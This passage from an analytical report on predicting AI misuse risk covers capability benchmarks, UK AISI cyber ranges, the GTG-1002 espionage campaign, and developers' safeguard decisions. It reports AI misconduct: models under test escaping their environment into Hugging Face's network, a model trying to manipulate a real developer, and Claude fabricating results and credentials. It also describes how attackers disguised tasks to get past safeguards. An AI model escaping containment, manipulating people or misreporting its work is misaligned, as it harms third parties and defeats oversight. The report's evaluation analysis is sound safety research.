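This one number, the common factor, captured 70.8% of the variation in results among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants). For the chat models, the average correlation between pairs of the 12 benchmarks was 0.675. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the common factor would account for about 70% of the variation, close to the measured 70.8%. So the common factor mainly reflects that models good at one test tend to be good at the others, which doesn't show that they have a single underlying ability.

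Ren and colleagues then compared the composite score with results on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They used rank correlations, which measure how similarly two scores order the models.

| WMDP subject | Correlation with composite score | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

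(The paper prints these figures as negative because it reverses the WMDP scores, so that less hazardous knowledge counts as safer.)

This is the best evidence in favour of both shortcuts. A regulator who knew only how much computation went into each of these models could have ranked them by hazardous knowledge quite accurately. In biology, computation predicted that knowledge slightly better than the composite score did, though the comparison covers only the 21 chat models for which the researchers had computation figures. *FUSE* found a similar pattern among newer commercial models.

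The high correlation also makes the knowledge test less useful. If general ability already predicts most of a model's WMDP ranking, a high score mainly shows that the model is generally capable. Some of the correlation may come from a shared format, since several of the 12 benchmarks are also multiple-choice tests. None of the 12 involves laboratory work or a human user.

The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. Ren and colleagues included everything from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest downloadable models of early 2024, but a developer usually has to compare models that are much closer together. If the models' general ability varied only a fifth as much and the scatter in their biology scores stayed the same, the correlation of 0.875, treated as an ordinary linear correlation, would fall to about 0.34. General ability may then be nearly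 useless for predicting which of two successive releases will score higher in biology, even though it separates weak models from strong ones.

Ren and colleagues also found that general ability was a weak predictor of whether safeguards would hold. Its correlation with resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) was between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models tended to be slightly less resistant, with many exceptions. This fits *FUSE*'s finding that knowledge predicted compliance poorly.

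### Predictions for models and tasks not yet seen

Correctly predicting how a new model will perform is harder than finding a correlation among existing ones. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto attempted such predictions in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They used the published results of about 100 existing models instead of training a series of new ones, which had been the usual but expensive way to study the effect of scale.

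They reduced those results to a few common factors and fitted an S-shaped curve between the factors and success on a harder task. With a single factor S, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bS))

where a and b are numbers fitted to the data. With a = 0 and b = 1, a score of −4 gives a success rate of 2%. Raising the score by two points at a time gives 12%, then 50%, then 88%. A task on which every current model nearly always fails can therefore come within reach after a few equal steps of general progress, and the curve can anticipate this if the weaker models' small successes contain enough information.

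The researchers fitted curves to weaker models and checked them against stronger ones that they had held back. They could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler benchmarks, as well as several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models. This is much better evidence than a correlation alone, because the stronger models' results could have contradicted the predictions. But the outcomes were also scores on automated tests, so the study supports predicting one benchmark from others and does not address whether people succeed more often when they use the model.

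No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a composite score to predict a new model's uplift and then tested the prediction in a trial. Such a test would need several trials in which similar people did the same task with models of different ability. Everyone in the AI group of Active Site's trial could use the same set of models, so the trial provides only one comparison, between that group and the group with only internet access. Anthropic's written trials do compare successive models, but with about ten people per group.

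Righetti suggests in his post for METR that the Active Site results are informative about many other threat models, partly because benchmark scores seem highly correlated across fields. That would be reasonable if the main uncertainty were the models' ability. But model scores in two fields can be highly correlated even when people fail for different reasons, for example because they lack manual skill in one field and can't get the materials in the other.

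### Why averages mislead

An average also hides weaknesses that can stop an attack. Suppose an attack has three steps that must all succeed, and each score is the chance of passing one step with the model's help. For simplicity, the chances are independent.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average | Chance of passing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 8% |
| Model B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 25% |
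| Model A, better at its strong steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Model A, better at its weak step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 24% |

Models A and B have the same average, but an attacker with model B is three times as likely to succeed. The last two rows are more worrying for a developer who watches only the average, because both improvements raise it from 0.63 to 0.70, but one hardly changes the attacker's chance of success while the other triples it.

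The average still limits the chance of passing every step. With three steps and an average of m, that chance can't exceed m³, which it reaches when all three steps are equally likely to be passed. An average of 0.2 therefore limits the chance to 0.8%, but with an average of 0.63, it could be anywhere from zero to 25%. Like the proxy benchmarks, a composite score is better at ruling danger out than at showing that it exists, but it can rule danger out only if the benchmarks cover all the steps that matter.

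In practice, composite capability scores leave out skills needed for misuse, and their weighting makes the omission worse. Principal component analysis gives more weight to benchmarks whose results correlate with the others. A skill that develops separately from general ability, such as interpreting a failed experiment from a photograph, would therefore get a low weight even if it were the bottleneck for misuse. A composite score would also be useless for a specialised biology model that can't read questions in English.

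A developer could multiply the step scores instead of averaging them, but would then have to know the steps and convert each score into a chance of success, which is the work the composite score was supposed to save. It is more practical to report each skill's score next to the composite and look closely at any release in which a previously weak skill improves sharply.

### A comparison with toxicology

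Toxicologists have been predicting harm from structure for longer. They use a molecule's chemical structure to estimate effects such as whether it will poison fish, so that they don't have to test every substance on animals. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging such methods. A method should have a defined outcome, an unambiguous procedure, a stated range of application, suitable measures of its fit and predictive power, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

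The comparison with AI is only an analogy, but it shows where the two shortcuts are weakest. Training computation comes closest to meeting the requirement for an unambiguous procedure, although Hooker notes that the rules don't settle how to count computation for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. "Systemic risk" is too vague to be a defined outcome. A better one would be that the model at least triples the share of laboratory novices who complete a stated task within eight weeks. The stated range might be general-purpose language models trained by current methods, which would exclude biological design tools. Researchers have measured predictive power for benchmark scores but not for uplift.

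More training gives a model more knowledge and better reasoning, which can plausibly improve its advice. But whether a person can act on that advice depends on things that neither training compute nor a composite ability score measures.

Toxicologists also use read-across, applying the test results for one substance to a similar one. Developers do something similar when they rely on an earlier model's tests for a minor update. Heim and Koessler accept this for small variations but recommend new tests periodically and for each new model family. Reusing earlier results is sensible if the developer has checked that the update didn't change the relevant skills. Two models with the same size and architecture can differ greatly in hazardous knowledge, as the experiments with filtered training data showed.

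The analogy fails in ways that make the AI problem harder. Toxicologists have laboratory results for thousands of substances and can hold some back to test a prediction, but there are only a handful of uplift trials. Training computation also describes a model much more crudely than chemical structure describes a molecule, and is more like a molecule's weight. Unlike a molecule, a model can gain abilities after the test when users add tools or train it further, and its users can become more skilled. Chemists can often restrict a prediction to substances similar to those already tested, but developers most need predictions for models more capable than any used in a trial.

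## Have cyber tests and recorded misuse borne the predictions out?

Forecasts of misuse are easiest to check in cybersecurity. Criminals and spies attack computer networks every day, and most attempts succeed or fail within hours or weeks. Testers can also have a model try to break into a copy of a company's network. This harms nobody but takes the same skills as breaking into the real one, whereas a safe laboratory task always differs in some way from the dangerous task it stands in for. Researchers can therefore compare simple cyber tests with more realistic ones, and both with recorded attacks.

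### From puzzles to networks

Written questions are the easiest cyber tests to run. Capture-the-flag challenges are more demanding because the model has to break into a small program or website and retrieve hidden text. Amazon used both to test its Nova Premier model in 2025, alongside studies with human experts. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), the automated tests counted only what the model solved in a single response. An attacker could keep trying, so a low score would have been weak evidence of safety.

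The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023. It uses 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error.

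AISI also estimates the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, so plans based on the November estimate would have greatly underestimated capabilities by the spring. Over a year, task length grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

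The short tasks can no longer measure how far ahead the newest models are. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens.

### The 32-step range

Real intrusions require many skills in sequence, so AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks with many computers and services. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. It has about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts inside the network without login details. It must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and then extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to do this.

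*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones, and that the model works as an agent with common security tools and up to 100 million tokens per run. The table gives the share of runs in which each model completed the whole range and whether it also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
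|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (2 of 10 in AISI's first report) | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs give only a rough success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, the later one would still do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time.

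Counting only complete runs can also hide steady progress. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that passed each one 90% of the time would finish only about 3% of its runs, and ten runs would probably include no success. It would need to pass each step about 96% of the time to finish 30% of its runs, and about 98% to finish 60%. A small improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview.

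In The Last Ones, no defenders watch the network, no defensive software blocks the model, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The designers also planted the weaknesses that the model has to find. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

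A failure on a range can be just as hard to interpret. When Mythos Preview first failed to complete Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and never reached the industrial equipment, so the test didn't measure its skill with that equipment.

### Networks with defences

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, introduces open ranges whose computers have some defences. Models completed a fair proportion of the tasks and sometimes got past the defences. But their results varied a lot from run to run, they struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in, and they left warning signals.

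In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testing company Irregular similarly reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion, the skill that matters most on a defended network, had therefore hardly improved, although the assessment's title describes a sharp increase in overall cyber capability.

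AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder cyber range with no planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's result implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

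The models had an easier task than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error let them reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The range might have remained unsolved for longer without the error, so this was not quite the intended test of AISI's forecast. The models still had to find a route nobody had planned, and they experimented and built tools in ways not seen on any earlier range.

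The simulated Zero Energy network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to intrusions, so the models had little need to avoid detection. It also had no cloud services or real users, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

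AISI has gone beyond simulation by having models examine its own staging environment, where engineers try out software before putting it into use. AISI reports that one model found a five-step chain through which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. The tokens cost less than £150, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed the problem. This is useful evidence because AISI had not built the flaw as a test, but it covers only one system, which was examined at AISI's own invitation.

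### No controlled trial with people

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to attack a realistic network with or without a model. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studied novices who used an AI agent on capture-the-flag challenges and found that the agent made it easier to get started. But the paper is mainly about teaching and learning. AISI did not measure how much the models in its Zero Energy test would help a human attacker.

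The gap matters less than it would in biology, because a model that can run the whole intrusion leaves its user little to do. But the user still has to get past the safeguards, choose a target, set up the software and notice when the model is wrong. A trial could provide data to replace some of the expert judgement in risk models such as SaferAI's.

Such a trial should be fairly cheap. People could attack a range in a few days, and software could record whether they succeeded. If a model raised the success rate from 5% to 50%, a trial with 15 people in each group, about a fifth as many as in Active Site's laboratory trial, would detect the difference about 83% of the time.

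### What the GTG-1002 campaign achieved

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the success rate was about 15%.

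Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The attackers claimed to be testing security for legitimate firms and split the campaign into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own.

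Outsiders can't compare the campaign with earlier tests of the model involved, because Anthropic's report doesn't name the version of Claude that the group used. AISI's estimate from the same year, that Sonnet 4.5 was reliable only on 16-minute tasks, gives a rough idea of what tests showed at the time. Such a model could be useful to attackers who divide the work into short tasks and check the results, even though it doesn't seem capable of running most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic says it had expected these abilities to grow, but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale.

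Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. They also complained that the report omitted indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders and check the account. Both complaints seem fair. The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on records outsiders can't examine. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, and Claude sometimes invented results or claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

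Even if the figure is accurate, it measures a share of the work, not uplift. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work and their time was the main limit, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. To tell whether each operation was more likely to succeed, we would need to know how the group would have done without Claude.

The campaign casts some doubt on one forecast. The simulated experts in SaferAI's risk models predicted that the AI tools of autumn 2025 would hinder skilled state attackers and perhaps mislead them. Claude did mislead this group at times, but the group still found it useful enough to build a campaign around.

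### When models under test reached real systems

In 2026, several models acted against real people or organisations during tests. These incidents are evidence of what models can do outside a simulation, but not of misuse, because nobody directed the models to cause harm.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 a model under test escaped its environment and broke into the live network of the AI company Hugging Face. In the same month, AISI compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models, giving the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, running without safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer.

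Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but this isn't a success rate for attacks, because the agents had been assigned a different task and the actions may not have achieved anything. The Hugging Face intrusion is stronger evidence of ability, because nobody had built that network for a test or removed its defences. It counters the common objection that success on cyber ranges might not carry over to real systems. But a single success doesn't show how often a model would succeed, and the affected systems were not a representative sample.

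Outsiders also don't know how many such incidents there have been. In a letter his office published in September, US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had released no logs of its own incidents and had not answered a question about how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Without both that number and the total number of tests, outsiders can't calculate a rate.

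The incidents have also made realistic testing harder. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and added tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access, which is safer but less realistic, because a model could look things up during a real attack.

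### What recorded attacks can confirm

Reports of AI-assisted attacks have become much more common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database of published reports, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. It classifies 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases as ones in which AI did the attack work itself instead of only assisting people. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI attack frameworks, but declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

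These reports support the general prediction that AI would do more of the work in real attacks. In November 2026, Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, run by a Russian-speaking operator. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. This matches a weakness seen in tests, where AgentCyberRange's models had also left warning signals.

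But noisy attacks are easier to detect, so they will be overrepresented in any list of detected attacks. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2026 used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild the malware if they did. Groups that do this well may never appear in the database.

Recorded attacks are much less useful for checking the forecast for a particular model. The database names a model in only 119 of its 289 cases, and 201 cases come from a single independent publisher. Even when investigators identify the attackers' software, they may not know which model it used. The New York Times reported on 4 December that hackers tied to China were suspected of using Artex, an open-source framework that directs AI models, to breach US government agencies. China denied it. The FBI had warned about Artex in November, but Gulf News' *US agency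 breaches raise alarm* reports that the warning didn't connect it to those breaches. Even proof that the hackers used Artex wouldn't show which model's evaluation to check.

Counts of recorded misuse also depend on how hard people look for it. If a company catches 20 of 100 malicious operations one year and 40 of 100 the next, it will report twice as many cases even though the number of operations hasn't changed.

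Threat reports, in which developers describe misuse of their own products, are the best source on what attackers asked a model to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers, because individual operators attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed large, skilled teams a year earlier. The cases make this plausible, but a threat report has no control group, so investigators have to guess how the same people would have done without Claude or with another company's model.

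Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how often people misuse Claude or how often the misuse succeeds.

### Blocked requests in biology

The same report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biological work that could also support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. It believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence.

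Safeguards clearly stopped the requested help in just one of the five cases, and then only briefly. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for experiments that would have made a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform regained access within days of a ban, and its developer began sending sensitive requests to other companies' models. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research.

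In another case, the filters restricted a virus researcher to Anthropic's weakest models for several weeks and thousands of messages. Anthropic estimates that the models' help was mostly clerical. In the remaining three cases, the filters largely allowed the work because it fell outside what they were designed to block. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour.

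These cases show that trained scientists at state-supported institutions want this help enough to evade access controls, which no test of a model could have shown, but not whether the help made dangerous work more likely to succeed. That is especially hard to judge when a request was blocked, because nobody learns whether the answer would have worked. If the filters are good, they will block the requests where a model would have helped most, and the remaining cases will mainly be those in which it helped little.

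Anthropic found almost no misuse of its most capable models in this period. All but one of the reported cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. In the exception, someone illicitly trained another model on a stronger model's answers. The most capable models also had the strongest safeguards, so these findings don't show that tests exaggerated the danger. For example, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. An absence of recorded biology misuse would therefore be very weak evidence about what the model could do without those blocks.

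A single company's records also can't show the total amount of misuse. When the blocked platform switched to a competitor's model, misuse of Claude fell in Anthropic's data, but the platform could continue the same work with the other model.

### Why a quiet record proves little

For a mass-casualty biological attack, the only record so far is an absence of AI-enabled cases. How much should that reassure anyone? Suppose that an attack has the same probability p in every period, and that the periods are independent. The chance of seeing no attack in n periods is (1 − p)ⁿ. A quiet record excludes, with 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. At the limit,

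(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no attack in 100 periods, the true rate could still be about 3% per period. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Forecasts of catastrophic attacks are usually far below that. Righetti estimates a 1.0% chance per year with a much more helpful future AI, and ruling out even that rate would take about 300 years without such an attack.

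A shorter record also does little to distinguish that figure from his 0.15% without AI help. Ten years without an event has a 90.4% probability at the higher rate and 98.5% at the lower. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 48% probability after those ten years.

The calculation also assumes that investigators would identify every AI-enabled attack. If they identified only half, 100 periods with no recorded attack would rule out only rates above about 6%.

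A bigger problem is that the months aren't comparable. The 100 months before December 2026 go back to August 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and quiet months in 2019 aren't evidence about the models of 2026. If we count only the eight months since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and all of them were quiet, we could rule out only rates above 31% a month. Even those eight months aren't fully comparable, because models and safeguards changed during them.

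One attack in a given year would be almost seven times as likely under Righetti's higher estimate as under his lower one, so it would shift the odds between the two estimates far more than a decade without an attack. The record for rare harms is therefore likely to look reassuring until one occurs and shows that a low forecast was wrong.

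## How do developers decide on incomplete evidence, and can outsiders check them?

A developer has to choose safeguards before release, usually without a trial of the new model and with little evidence from past attacks. Until early 2025, developers often relied on low test results to decide that a model didn't need stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Once models began to beat experts on written biology tests, developers found it much harder to show that they were safe this way. They started adding safeguards to models that nobody had shown to be dangerous, because they couldn't rule the danger out.

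### From "shown to be dangerous" to "not ruled out"

| Model | Threshold in question | Developer's finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help for people with basic technical training in making weapons of mass destruction | Not ruled out | Release with stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm | No definitive evidence | Release with stronger safeguards |
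| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | "Critical" ability in cyberattacks | Not ruled out | Pause some internal work and tighten controls |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Critical" ability in cyberattacks | Reached | Release with stronger safeguards and restricted access to advanced cyber functions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Help with known weapons, and replacement of rare experts on novel ones | First reached, second not | Strict safeguards for the public, looser ones for vetted users |

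The policy Anthropic applied to Opus 4 required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was well below one. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company still didn't know whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards after trials, expert testing and benchmarks, so it applied them as a precaution. They included filters against a narrow class of weapons-related answers and over 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic could remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

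OpenAI made a similar choice two months later for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the model as "High" capability in biology, although it acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

"Critical" is the level above "High" in OpenAI's policy. A model reaches it for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out this level for Astra after a few days of testing in August.

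By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and built working attacks on both.

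This is strong evidence of skill, but it is narrower than the threshold, which refers to "many" systems. Irregular had also found that Astra failed against fully hardened targets, though testers may differ on what counts as hardened. OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher designation, because wrongly clearing such a model would be worse than overrating it.

OpenAI still released Astra two days after the designation, after judging that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. In the company's tests of prompts designed to get past refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show how likely misuse is. Once a developer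 accepts that a model is dangerous without safeguards, the decision to release it depends on predicting how well the safeguards will work, which capability evaluations don't measure.

Anthropic's policy has changed too. According to *Section 2*, the version it adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. CB-1, one of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, means that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on the Mythos Preview system card, records that Anthropic thought this model had probably crossed CB-1 but considered the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". In July, Anthropic "treated" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in September it judged outright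 that Mythos 5.1 had them.

The uncertainty has therefore moved up to CB-2, the level at which a model could functionally replace rare experts in developing a novel weapon. The wording of this upper threshold has also changed. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes part of an earlier definition, which was about raising a second-tier state weapons programme to first-tier level. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 itself first referred to helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and now refers to replacing world-leading specialists throughout a novel weapon's development. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, so a finding that a model falls short of CB-2 may not mean the same thing before and after the change.

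Some of Anthropic's conclusions also depend on earlier ones. In May 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond the company's most capable existing model. Comparing a new model with an older one is a sensible way to save testing time, but if Anthropic had underestimated the older model, it would repeat the mistake with the newer one.

### What a negative test result is worth

A developer might keep safeguards on a model that passed its tests because even a small chance that the model is dangerous can justify them. Suppose that safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit and prevent all the harm, while releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 50 units. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, the expected loss without safeguards is 50 × p, so using safeguards gives a lower expected loss whenever p is above 2%.

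The developer starts with a 10% probability and runs a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 70% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 270 | 22.9% |
| Cleared | 20 | 630 | 3.1% |

The figure for a cleared model comes from Bayes' rule:

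P(dangerous | cleared) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.02 / 0.65 ≈ 3.1%

A reassuring test result cuts the probability of danger by more than two thirds, to 3.1%, but that is still above the 2% threshold, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the result. If that is the only decision the test could inform, running it is a waste of money.

The developer could release a cleared model without safeguards if the test caught more than about 87% of dangerous models. Reducing false alarms would not make this possible, because even if the test cleared every safe model, a cleared model would still have a 2.2% chance of being dangerous.

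The answer would also change if the developer had started with a probability below about 6.7%, or if a second, equally good test came back negative. The second negative result would lower the probability to 0.9% if the tests' errors were independent, but they often aren't. Testers who failed to draw out the model's ability in the first test may well fail in the same way in the second.

Weaker safeguards raise the break-even point. If they prevented only half the harm, the break-even point would be 4%, and the developer would no longer add them to a cleared model.

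The consequences of a wrong decision matter as much as the probabilities. Neither Anthropic's statement on Opus 4 nor OpenAI's two statements on Astra quantifies those consequences, so outsiders can't tell how high a probability of danger either company would accept.

### The cost of blocking useful work

Safeguards can also hinder people with legitimate requests. Hindustan Times reported that an August update to Fable 5's strict biology filters cut false blocks of ordinary questions by about 85%. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some that don't seem related to cybersecurity.

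In the example, suppose the safeguards cause a loss of 2 instead of 1, all of it from false blocks. The break-even probability would be 4%, and the developer would release a cleared model without safeguards. Cutting false blocks by 85% would lower the loss to 0.3 and the break-even probability to 0.6%. If the better filters stop harmful requests just as well, it makes sense to use them even on models that are unlikely to be dangerous.

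False blocks can also increase the harm that blocking is meant to reduce. A security team that can't use a model to find flaws in its own software may leave those flaws for attackers to find. Both companies reduce this problem by offering restricted access to vetted users, but they then have to predict which users are trustworthy.

A company's commercial interests are a poor guide to the right balance. The company may lose customers over a false block, but most of the harm from a catastrophic attack would fall on other people.

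### What system cards leave out

Outsiders learn about most of these decisions from system cards, also called model reports. Ho and Berg found that the cards gave too little information about biological evaluations other than benchmarks for readers to tell what the results meant.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard meant to fix this. It contains 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat, how it was built and scored, elicitation, the model's results, human baselines, and how the developer interpreted the findings. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation. The standard covers only reporting, so a model card could meet every criterion and still describe a poor test.

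*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria. Sixteen of the criteria were each met, partly or fully, by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave a sample question or a full account of elicitation.

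The omissions could mislead readers. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model had to pick one answer. Under SecureBio's stricter marking, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement, possibly because the easier format couldn't separate the two models.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that the model beat experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although one human score came from a harder version of the test. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.

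None of the three reports stated concretely what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally, but neither explained how it would weigh a mixture of good and bad results. This matters especially under the "cannot rule out" standard, because a developer can nearly always say that it cannot rule something out. Readers therefore need to know which results would have made it remove safeguards, add more or hold back the release. Reed and colleagues ask only that developers publish an indicative set of such results in advance, not a binding formula.

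Their comparison has limits. The reports came out before the STREAM standard existed, they came from companies that were already among the most open, and all three researchers had helped write the standard. However, the researchers sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before publishing.

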